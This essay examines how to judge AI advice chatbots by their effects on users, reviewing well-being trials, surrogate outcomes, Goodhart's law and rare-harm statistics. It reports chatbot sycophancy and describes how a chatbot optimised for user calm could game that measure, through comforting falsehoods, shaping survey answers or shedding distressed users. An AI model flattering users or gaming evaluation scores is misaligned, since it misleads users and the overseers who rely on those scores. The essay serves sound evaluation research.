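# Judging AI advisors by their effects on users when their advice cannot be checked

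## What it means to judge an advisor by its effects

People often ask AI chatbots for advice about their own lives. For example, a hospital nurse might describe her night shifts, her manager and her savings to a chatbot and ask whether she should leave her job. The chatbot might suggest that she stay until spring and look for other jobs in the meantime. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed a million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude and found that roughly 6% contained a request for personal guidance, and 26% of those requests concerned work and careers. A UK government trial that Anthropic cites found that many users do what the chatbot suggests.

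Nobody can mark the chatbot's answer right or wrong, because the nurse will only see the outcome of the choice she makes. If she stays and is miserable, leaving might still have been worse, and if she leaves and thrives, she might also have thrived on the ward under a new manager.

The usual way to judge advice is a content check, which examines whether its claims are true or sound. Where a content check isn't possible, one can look instead at downstream effects, meaning changes the advisor causes in a user's feelings, beliefs, conduct or circumstances, during the conversation or later. The idea is that if an advisor's users become calmer, better informed and less dependent on it, its advice is probably good, even if nobody can grade any single piece of it. Christian writers judged visions and religious revivals in much the same way centuries ago.

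### Why the content is hard to check

Sometimes the judge lacks the expertise to check the advice. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelance workers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Specialists had verified the answers, so someone with the right expertise could have checked the advice. For each question, the participants saw an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about twenty minutes. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. They finished with 73% to 74% of the questions correct, while the model alone scored 75%, so their research gained them nothing over believing the model. Recchia and colleagues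 caution that expert judges might do better.

In other cases, people find out too late whether the advice was good. The nurse's hospital may close her ward next year, or the clinic she is considering may turn out to be worse. By the time anyone knows, she and many others who asked similar questions will have acted on the advice they got.

The remaining obstacle is that experts disagree. In a Stanford-led study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes on a shared scoring guide, then separately scored each answer on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the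 share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most over answers to people who were hallucinating or suicidal, and least over answers about attention deficit disorder.

One psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 out of 5 for being clear about the limits of an AI, and a colleague gave 163 of those same answers a 2. They disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. In interviews, the strict rater explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was content if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which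 neither of them thinks is right. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that when the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists split almost evenly.

The exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern, because there were only three raters and the intraclass correlation falls when the rated answers are similar. Agreement varied in other panels. The 27 clinicians in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reached only 0.31 when they rated concerning chatbot behaviour. Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reached 0.77, on a scale that corrects for chance, when they applied a structured scoring guide to 90 simulated conversations involving suicide risk. In an earlier round of the same project, described in the *VERA-MH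 Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians had matched each other only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the item. A tighter guide can therefore probably reduce disagreement. Even in the better round, though, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations with simulated adolescents, clinicians struggled to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety after two training sessions.

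A scoring guide can get clinicians to agree on whether a chatbot probed for suicide risk, but their agreement doesn't show whether the probing helped the person. One of the Stanford study's psychiatrists told the researchers, "There's no blood test for a good response." The best argument for looking at effects is that the things that matter, such as whether a user seeks help and improves over time, emerge later and elsewhere, as Jafari and colleagues point out.

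### Calmer, better informed, less dependent

A user becomes calmer if their distress or anxiety falls. Researchers mostly measure this by asking users to rate how they feel on a numbered scale before the conversation, straight after it, and ideally again some weeks later. Psychiatry's standard depression questionnaire also relies on self-report, so this weakness isn't specific to chatbot research. But a calmer user may not be better off. A psychiatrist in the Stanford study worried about a chatbot reassuring somebody that they are doing fine, which feels supportive at the time but may delay treatment for years.

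Becoming better informed means coming to hold more accurate beliefs about the facts that bear on the decision. Researchers can measure this with a quiz before and after the advice, or by asking for probabilities, as Recchia and colleagues did. A participant who goes from 50% to 80% confidence in an answer feels surer either way, but is better informed if the answer is right and worse informed if it is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires an answer key, so someone still has to check the content. For the nurse, a quiz could cover her notice period, the pay at nearby hospitals and how many months her savings would last, but not whether she should leave. The measure is still useful, because a good deal of bad advice rests on mistakes about facts like these, but it cannot replace a content check where no one knows the facts.

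Dependence is reliance on an advisor that weakens a person's ability or willingness to manage without it. Researchers can use logs to measure how often someone comes back and questionnaires to ask how hard it would be to stop. A more direct test is to take the advisor away and see how the person copes with the next decision. Usage alone is ambiguous, because a nurse who stops writing to a chatbot may trust her own judgment more, or she may have found the chatbot useless and moved to another one.

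The three effects can move in different directions. A comforting falsehood makes a user calmer but worse informed, and honest news about her savings might worry her while improving her understanding.

### Control groups

Suppose the nurse is calmer on Friday than she was on Monday, when she asked the chatbot her question. She might have calmed down anyway, because people tend to seek advice when things are at their worst, and bad weeks often pass without help. To tell whether the chatbot helped, researchers need a control group of comparable people who did not get its advice. The surest way to make the groups comparable is to assign people to them at random. Conversation records alone cannot provide this comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would have asked instead.

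The economist Steven Levitt found a way to build a control group for the nurse's question. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports on a website where undecided people tossed a virtual coin and answered surveys two and six months later. People tossed the coin 2,186 times for the question "Should I quit my job?" At six months, those who had quit were 1.9 points happier, on a ten-point scale, than those who had stayed. That comparison is almost useless as a guide to what quitting does, because people with a better offer are more likely both to quit and to be happy afterwards.

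The coin avoids this problem because chance alone decides who sees heads. Heads raised the share of people who quit by about 7 percentage points, and Levitt's estimates imply that the heads group was about 0.36 points happier than the tails group. If the coin affected happiness only by changing whether people quit, the whole difference must come from the 7% whose decision it changed. Dividing 0.36 by 0.07 gives a gain of about 5.2 points per person in that 7%.

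A gain of that size is hard to believe, and the margin of error is huge, from 0.7 to 9.7 points. At two months the estimate was 0.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many participants never returned the later survey, in part because the study ended first. The result also applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them. Even with over two thousand tosses and true random assignment, Levitt could not precisely estimate the effect of one career decision on happiness. Detecting the effect of a single conversation would probably require a lot of users.

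### Surrogate outcomes

A control group shows whether an effect is real, but not whether it is the right effect to measure. A surrogate outcome is an easily measured result that researchers use in place of the one that matters. For example, they might use mood ratings after a chat to judge whether users' lives are going better.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, which can degenerate into a fatal loss of rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, randomly assigning them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten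 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, rose 3.6-fold by the figures in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. That review also criticizes doctors for applying the result to heart patients quite unlike those in the trial. Suppressing extra beats was a poor surrogate for survival in CAST, but that doesn't discredit every use of flecainide or every surrogate.

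A smaller trial of a related drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can hide harm completely. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 48 patients received lorcainide and 47 a placebo. Within six weeks, 9 of the lorcainide patients and 1 of the placebo patients had died. Among the patients still available for a heart recording, severe rhythm disturbances appeared in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators called the drug effective against arrhythmia, but the patients who had died had no recordings and so were missing from the comparison. A survey of a chatbot's current users has the same gap, because users who left in disgust or despair don't fill it in.

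### Goodhart's law

The CAST doctors picked their surrogate in good faith, and nobody was trying to push it up for its own sake. Matters get worse when somebody does. Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of intelligent agents, passes on a classification of four mechanisms by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each has a counterpart among chatbots:

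- Regressional: the measure correlates only imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball, so a top score is partly luck. The chatbot with the calmest users this month probably isn't quite as good as it looks.
- Extremal: the relation holds in the ordinary range and breaks beyond it. Somewhat calmer users may decide better, while users whom nothing worries may not.
- Causal: the measure goes along with the goal without producing it. If people with good prospects are calm, soothing someone does not improve her prospects.
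- Adversarial: somebody who wants a different result learns to produce the score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ the error, and study how $G$ changes among cases scoring above a threshold as that threshold rises. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising. With a variance of 2 for the goal, 1 for the error and no correlation between them, each extra point on the threshold adds about two-thirds of a point to the expected goal. They call this benign, although the measure loses its ability to distinguish better from worse among the top scorers.

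They then construct a case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve, and where large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had called this harmful form the strong law. They called it the weak law when further optimization is merely useless.

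Ordinary questionnaire noise, with people ticking 6 when they mean 7, looks more like the benign case. Flattery looks more like the heavy tail, since it may produce a very high score with little or no benefit. Which case fits real chatbots is an empirical question that the mathematics can't settle. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in training. Higher scores go with better answers early on, but harder optimisation drives a model towards unusual answers that were rare in the scoring system's own training, and superficial features come to dominate. Developers who train on user ratings run this risk.

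### How much one calmer user proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far an observed effect should change one's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be sound or a flatterer. Of a sound advisor's users, 70% become calmer, and of a flatterer's, 65%. One user becomes calmer. The probability that the advisor is sound is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.65} \approx 0.52$$

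If 70% of a sound advisor's users become calm, and nearly as many of a flatterer's do, then seeing one calm user raises the probability that the advisor is sound only from 50% to 52%. The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so a less common effect can be better evidence. Perhaps 60% of a sound advisor's users drop a false belief about their situation, compared with 30% of a flatterer's. Seeing one such user raises the probability from 50% to 67%.

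Collecting more users helps only if one already knows how often each kind of advisor calms its users. With the first pair of rates, and users who respond independently, 70 calmer users out of 100 would raise the belief that the advisor is sound to 64%, and 700 out of 1,000 would raise it past 99%. But one may not know which rate belongs to which advisor. Frank advice can be upsetting, so the flatterer may calm 70% of users and the sound advisor 65%. If both arrangements are equally likely, 700 calmer users out of 1,000 would leave the belief at exactly 50%, and so would 700,000 out of a million.

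To learn the rates, researchers need some advisors whose quality they have established by other means. They could test advisors on questions with known answers, or follow users and a control group for long enough to see how things turned out. Either way, the easier measure can be trusted only because it was checked against a harder one, and that check may no longer hold when the advisors change.

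### Ways to game an effect measure

Gaming means raising a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. If developers select a chatbot for how calm its users are, it could gradually start gaming that measure in any of the following ways.

- It may change how users report. If the chatbot remarks on how much lighter the nurse sounds just before the questionnaire appears, she may tick a higher number while feeling exactly the same. A second witness helps here. Levitt invited his participants to name a friend or relative, and surveyed those people too.
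- It may change what users believe. The chatbot assures the nurse that her savings will last a year when they will last four months. She really is calmer, and her friends would confirm it, so only a check of the facts exposes the problem.
- The score also rises if the users get easier. A chatbot that sends everyone in serious trouble elsewhere keeps the mild cases, and one that upsets people loses them before the survey. Random assignment protects against this only if researchers account for everyone they assigned, including those who left.
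- Harm may fall outside the measuring period. A rating at the end of a chat cannot register a resignation the nurse regrets in the autumn. Levitt's own numbers looked quite different at two months and at six, and there is no reason to expect harms to be more punctual than benefits.
- Or the harm may fall on other people. Anthropic's automated classifier found sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, in 25% of conversations about relationships, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. One common pattern was for Claude to agree that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The user may well leave such a conversation calmer, and nobody sends the partner a questionnaire.

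## Trials that measured well-being after a conversation with a chatbot

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, had 2,302 adults talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes and then tracked how they felt. Most of them discussed a problem in their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three-quarters of the people who got advice later said they had followed it. The people who got advice ended up feeling no better than those who had chatted about their hobbies.

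### How the UK trial worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and roughly matched the adult population of the UK. They first answered questionnaires about their mood and well-being. Then they chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they felt undervalued at work. Each person then had one of nine kinds of conversation, assigned at random, all with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the most widely used at the time.

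Eight of the nine groups, 2,046 people in total, had advice conversations, each with a different combination of three features. The researchers gave the model either a long set of safety rules, such as checking whether a suggestion might be unsuitable for this person and referring people to experts, or only a short reminder to keep the user safe. They also varied whether they asked the model for concrete steps or general advice, and whether it saw the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The remaining 256 people were the control group, who talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

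Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them filled in the questionnaires again and said whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

A chat about hobbies is a demanding comparison. People may feel better after describing a problem simply because something attentive answered them, and comparing them with people who talked to nobody would not separate that effect from the value of the advice. In this trial, both groups talked to the same model for the same length of time, so a difference in well-being must come from what they talked about and what the chatbot suggested. But because every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether talking to one is better than doing nothing.

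### Who followed the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control group also received advice because GPT-4o makes suggestions about almost anything. It offered about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even in the conversations about hobbies.

People did not become noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the main piece of advice in each conversation and rate how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe still said they had followed the advice.

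Most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the figures for high-stakes problems come from few people. Participants also reported whether they had followed the advice from memory, weeks later, to the researchers who were paying them. A person who went for one extra walk and a person who quit their job would both count as having followed it. Still, the 16-point gap between the groups is hard to explain by politeness alone, because the control group had the same reason to be polite.

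Access to personal information raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The safety rules and the request for concrete steps made no reliable difference. A newer Google DeepMind trial gives some reason to doubt Luettgau and colleagues' suggestion that the effect may be larger when a chatbot builds up information about someone over months. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another group's had a summary of an intake survey, and the last group's had neither. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people came mainly from repeated exposure, and personalisation added less. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. However, five days is a short time,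 and this trial too had no group without a chatbot.

### What happened to their well-being

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as depression, anxiety, sleep and social life, into one well-being score. They used factor analysis, which looks for a single underlying quantity that makes the answers to many questions rise and fall together. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about one, so a difference of 0.2 would conventionally count as small.

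Right after the conversation, the change in well-being was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The paper's summary describes the early result as advice temporarily reducing well-being. This is easy to misread, because the reduction is relative to the control group, whose well-being had risen for a while after a pleasant chat about hobbies. By the follow-up, well-being in both the advice and control groups was roughly back to its starting level.

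Personalised advice did slightly better than advice without personal information, by 0.05 at follow-up, but it did only as well as the hobby conversations. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal details probably offset some of the negative effect of dwelling on a problem.

The interval at follow-up is narrow enough to exclude all but a tiny average advantage over small talk, at least on this score. Small trials that find no difference are often too imprecise to rule one out.

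The score may not have been able to detect the benefits of good advice. Suppose the nurse from the opening section had taken part, and the chatbot had persuaded her to ask her manager for fewer night shifts. If the manager had agreed, her life would have improved in a way she would readily describe, but her answers to 90 questions about mood, bodily symptoms, friendships and so on might hardly have changed within three weeks. The scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between any two of the three measurements, so they mostly reflect lasting differences between people. In Levitt's coin-toss study, even quitting a job had no detectable effect after two months.

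The result is therefore strong evidence that talking through a problem with GPT-4o does not make people generally happier than other chats do. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, because sound and useless advice could both have produced a difference close to zero.

### Why the followers' gains prove little

The average includes people who ignored the advice. By the follow-up, well-being had risen by 0.11 more among people who followed the advice than among people in the same groups who did not. Those who followed it also rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?"

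The control group shows the same pattern. Controls who followed a suggestion about their hobby gained 0.17 more than controls who did not, and rated the advice about one point higher. If following advice on a troubled marriage goes with no more improvement than following advice on a hobby, the marriage advice probably did not cause the improvement.

Participants who later said they had followed the advice already reported higher well-being in the questionnaires that everyone filled in straight after the conversation, before anyone had time to follow the advice. They were ahead by 0.05 in the advice groups and 0.13 in the control group. Part of the gap must therefore come from differences between people who follow advice, or say they do, and people who don't. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants were already readier to change their lives, and that some may have reported both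 following the advice and feeling better because they thought the study expected it.

To measure the effect of following the advice, researchers would have to randomly influence who follows it, as Levitt's coin did. For example, they could send reminders to a random half of the people who got advice. The comparison with the hobby group cannot measure this effect, because its members followed different advice on different topics.

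### Safe advice that did not help

GPT-4o looked much better when judged by the content of the same conversations. A second AI model screened each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to rewrite any message flagged as harmful. The researchers later read the flagged messages and concluded that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

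The 0.09% figure depends on how well the filter recognised harm. To train it, the researchers had doctors, therapists, coaches and counsellors rate about 6,700 examples of advice from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). These professionals had much the same trouble agreeing as the Stanford psychiatrists. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across the subject areas, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers left out the raters who agreed least with the others, and the examples that still divided the rest. The filter was then 96% accurate at telling clearly safe examples from clearly harmful ones. But nobody knows how it handled messages that would have divided the experts, and the researchers reviewed only what it flagged, so the 0.09% excludes any harmful message it missed.

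Even if the safety figure is exactly right, it is consistent with the finding on well-being. The raters checked for departures from good professional practice. Advice to keep regular hours or talk to a friend passes that test whether or not it helps, and most people have heard it before. So the same conversations could score almost perfectly on safety and lead three-quarters of users to act, yet bring no measurable benefit over small talk. A developer who published only the safety score and the share of users who acted would make the advice look excellent.

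### What 2,302 people could not show

No participant reported seeing harmful or distressing content. This sounds reassuring, but rare harms can easily escape a trial of this size. Suppose each user has a probability $p$ of such an experience, independently of the others. The probability that none of $n$ users has one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If the true rate is $p$, the chance that a trial of $n$ people has no cases falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. When a trial finds no cases, statisticians therefore take $3/n$ as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. They call this the rule of three. For 2,302 people the limit is 3/2,302, or about 1 in 770. Leaving out the controls, who did not ask for personal advice, raises it to about 1 in 680. At a rate of 1 in 770, a million people who asked a chatbot for advice would include about 1,300 cases. The trial does not suggest that the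 rate is close to that high, but it cannot rule that out.

The limit is looser for the people of most concern. If one participant in fifty had been at real risk of a crisis, that would be 46 people, and seeing no cases among 46 people is consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 15.

The rule also assumes that the researchers would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007), a guide for reviewers of medical treatments, advises asking how rigorously a study looked for harms. Checklists and active monitoring turn up many more side effects than waiting for patients to report them. The guide also warns that trials often exclude the patients most likely to be harmed, and that harms that are new, rare or slow to develop seldom appear in trial reports.

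All of this applies to the UK trial. Its participants came from the general population and had one conversation each, while the alarming press reports mostly concern distressed people who talked to chatbots for a long time. The trial also used a filter to remove the worst messages, which ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have. It therefore tested the safety of GPT-4o with that filter, over a single conversation. Records of real conversations, which a later section covers, are a better place to look for severe harm.

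For common harms, the trial did have a useful comparison. Luettgau and colleagues counted the people whose depression or anxiety scores got meaningfully worse between the first questionnaire and the follow-up, or crossed the usual threshold for a possible disorder. About 6% to 8% of people in every group did, including the control group, which had talked about hobbies. Without that group, the well over a hundred people who got worse after taking advice from an AI could have looked like evidence of harm. But 256 controls are too few for a precise comparison. If 7% of people would have deteriorated anyway, the advice could have added two or three percentage points without anyone being able to tell.

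### A chatbot for breakups

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and the researchers only gave it written instructions. Tools built for a particular kind of distress might do better. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot they designed, called *overit*. They recruited 254 adults in the US and UK who had been through a breakup, on average a year and a half earlier. They randomly assigned 121 to use the chatbot and 133 to fill in surveys only.

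The chatbot leads people through a fixed sequence in about 20 minutes. It asks what happened, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questions the evidence for it, and helps the person consider other explanations. Because a model trained to please tends to agree with whatever a distressed person says, the researchers used two separate requests at each turn. One request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model produces the reply, and the other checks the recent exchanges for progress. The conversation cannot move on to other explanations until that check finds that the person has named a core belief.

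The main outcome was a breakup distress questionnaire with scores from 16 to 64. After seven days, scores had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychological research. After about a month, scores were 9.8 points below their starting level in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. It shrank because the control group kept recovering, as people usually do after a breakup. Menzel and colleagues think the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was coming anyway. That would still be worthwhile, because users would have a few easier weeks.

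About a third of the participants did not complete the seven-day survey. The measured effect would be too large if they dropped out because the chatbot had put them off or upset them. If the 42 people missing from the chatbot group had improved only as much as the average control, that group's improvement would fall from 9.2 points to 7.3, still about twice that of the controls. If none of the 42 had improved at all, it would fall to 6.0. Dropout could account for a good part of the effect, but only quite pessimistic assumptions would make the effect disappear.

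The control group is a bigger problem. Its members talked to nobody, so the trial does not show whether questioning a painful belief helped or whether any friendly conversation would have done the same. Expectations may also have affected the results. The controls only filled in questionnaires in an app, yet 19% of them reported a sudden insight about their breakup, and on average they rated the app 4.8 out of 7 for empathy and support. A chatbot that responds to users could presumably score higher on both measures, whatever it said.

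Only the chatbot group also saw their distress score converted into a "breakup recovery score" out of 100, which could have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues reply that the improvement held in the one-month survey, which ran outside the app and showed no such score. The display is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although it may have inflated the result at seven days. Menzel and colleagues call for a comparison with a chatbot that is supportive but doesn't challenge beliefs, which would answer most of these objections.

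### An app for students

Flourish is a well-being app built around a chatbot named Sunnie, which talks with users about their mood and suggests exercises such as journaling or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates on three US campuses to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list.

Students with the app reported somewhat more positive feelings, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging than the controls. By the sixth week the difference in positive feelings was 0.33 standard deviations. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Cachia and colleagues say this is because most of the students weren't ill, which is plausible, since people with few symptoms have little room to improve.

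This trial also shows that without a control group, an app can look more or less helpful than it is. Loneliness fell in both groups as the term went on, so anyone comparing only the app users' scores before and after would have credited the app with the effect of students making friends. Mindfulness stayed level among students with the app and fell among those without it. The same comparison would have shown no benefit, although the app may well have protected students from a decline.

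The positive results are fragile, though. The researchers tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some would look good by luck. The smallest p-value for the app's effect over time was 0.013, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the app did nothing. With the eleven measures in the main results table, the strictest common correction for testing many outcomes would require a p-value below 0.0045, so none of them would pass. Several related measures did move in the same direction, which makes pure luck less likely, but a general tendency among students with the app to give more positive answers would produce the same pattern. The researchers had told those students that they would be using a "science-based well-being app", so the students could guess what it was supposed to do.

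### Ash users without a control group

In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, for four weeks without a control group. Average life satisfaction rose from 5.0 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.4 to 5.0. Users also reported better relationships and left home slightly more often. The gains were between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations.

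Many of these users may have been recovering from an unusually bad period anyway. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that this return towards the usual level, known as "regression to the mean", may explain part of their results.

A much larger experiment, *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (Kaveladze, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), suggests how strong such a drift can be. It randomly assigned 7,505 American adults with symptoms of depression to one of twelve ten-minute online self-help programmes or to an educational programme about trout. Four weeks later, the people who had learned about trout scored 3 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire than at the start, an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations. That is more than twice the largest gain among Ash users. The comparison is rough because the studies used different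 questions and the megastudy selected people for their symptoms, which makes regression to the mean stronger. But people can clearly improve as much as Ash users did without an effective chatbot.

The study also included only people who answered the survey in the fourth week, which left out anyone who had stopped using Ash by then. Half of those included had spent at least 39 hours in the app over the four weeks, or about 84 minutes a day, though some of this may have been idle time. People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more. The researchers take this as a hint that apps should encourage regular use, but people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a habit. The baseline is also doubtful, because the first questionnaire appeared at the end of the first session and could not capture changes during it.

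Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users how strongly they agreed that they had special abilities that others lack, because a flattering chatbot might inflate people's view of themselves. The average answer did not change. This is mildly reassuring about typical users, but an average over 1,284 people would barely move if a few of them became convinced that they had such abilities.

A later study of the same product, *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), does have a comparison group, made up of people who registered but never became active. Active users reported better mental and physical health than this group and functioned better at work. But the groups were self-selected. Someone too ill or overwhelmed to use an app would count as inactive, and the paper warns against interpreting the differences as effects of the product.

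### Comparing the studies

| Study | Comparison group | Well-being result | Ties to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies with the same model | No difference after two to three weeks | Government institute testing OpenAI's model; two of ten authors list an affiliation with Limbic AI, a mental health AI company |
| Menzel and colleagues | Surveys only | Less breakup distress: 0.70 standard deviations at seven days, 0.26 at one month | The researchers designed the chatbot; the preprint has no statement on funding or competing interests |
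| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Small gains in positive feelings and belonging; none on depression, anxiety or stress | Two of six authors work for the company and sit on its board; another advises it and holds shares |
| Van Swearingen and colleagues | None | Gains of 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations over four weeks | Two of four authors work for the company, one received a stipend from it, and one discloses compensation or funding from it |

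The UK trial was the only study in the table whose researchers had no stake in the product. It also had the most demanding control group, and it found no benefit. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the other results to financial interest. For example, the UK trial tested a general chatbot on mostly mild problems, while *overit* was built for one specific kind of distress. Some of the developers also took steps that make bias harder. Cachia and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, published their data, and had the authors without ties to the company run recruitment and data collection. Menzel and colleagues also registered their trial in advance. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem for the Ash study than its authors' employer, because even a disinterested team could not have told from the same data whether the app worked.

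### When a well-being score is informative

A well-being score is evidence about the quality of advice if good advice would change it and a pleasant but useless conversation would not. The UK trial used its hobby group to control for the effect of pleasant conversation, but its well-being score may have been too broad to detect the benefit of good advice on a narrow problem. The breakup trial measured the specific distress that the chatbot was meant to relieve, in people who had some of it, but its design could not rule out that any friendly chat would have worked as well.

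The experiment by Kaveladze and colleagues measured depression directly in people who had symptoms of it, and its control group took a lesson on trout that lasted as long as the self-help programmes. Immediately after the session, participants in nearly all twelve programmes had more hope and a greater sense of control than those who took the trout lesson. After four weeks, only two programmes had reduced depression more than the trout lesson, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The best programme lowered depression scores by 0.76 points more than the control. Without a control group, it would have seemed to lower them by nearly 4 points, about four-fifths of which would have happened anyway.

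The early scores were also an unreliable guide to the later ones, so a mood rating at the end of a chat is a poor surrogate for how someone will be doing a month later. Programmes that gave people a greater sense of control on the day tended to do so four weeks later as well, with a correlation of 0.66 across the twelve. For hopelessness the correlation was only 0.34, which with twelve programmes could easily be chance. After four weeks, people who had taken the self-help programmes reported slightly less readiness to change than people who had read about trout. Kaveladze and colleagues wonder whether the programmes had raised hopes and then disappointed them, but they also suggest more innocent explanations, such as that the trout group was still waiting for the help they had signed up for.

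Even if a trial with a good control group found lasting relief, it would not show whether the user had come to believe something true. One participant in the breakup trial reported realising after the chat that "I did everything the best I could" and that a trusted person had failed them. Menzel and colleagues see such statements as signs that people had revised their beliefs. This participant may have been blaming themselves unfairly for months, but the chatbot had heard only the participant's account.

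## Experiments with flattering assistants: feeling helped and being better informed

Several research teams have tried to separate feeling helped from being better informed by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that tends to agree with them or one that is more likely to disagree. Participants mostly liked the agreeable chatbot at least as much as the other one, even in an experiment where it helped them far less with a task that had a right answer.

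### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, sent 11,587 messages to 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, and counted how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or was planning to do. Two thousand of the messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. In one post, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

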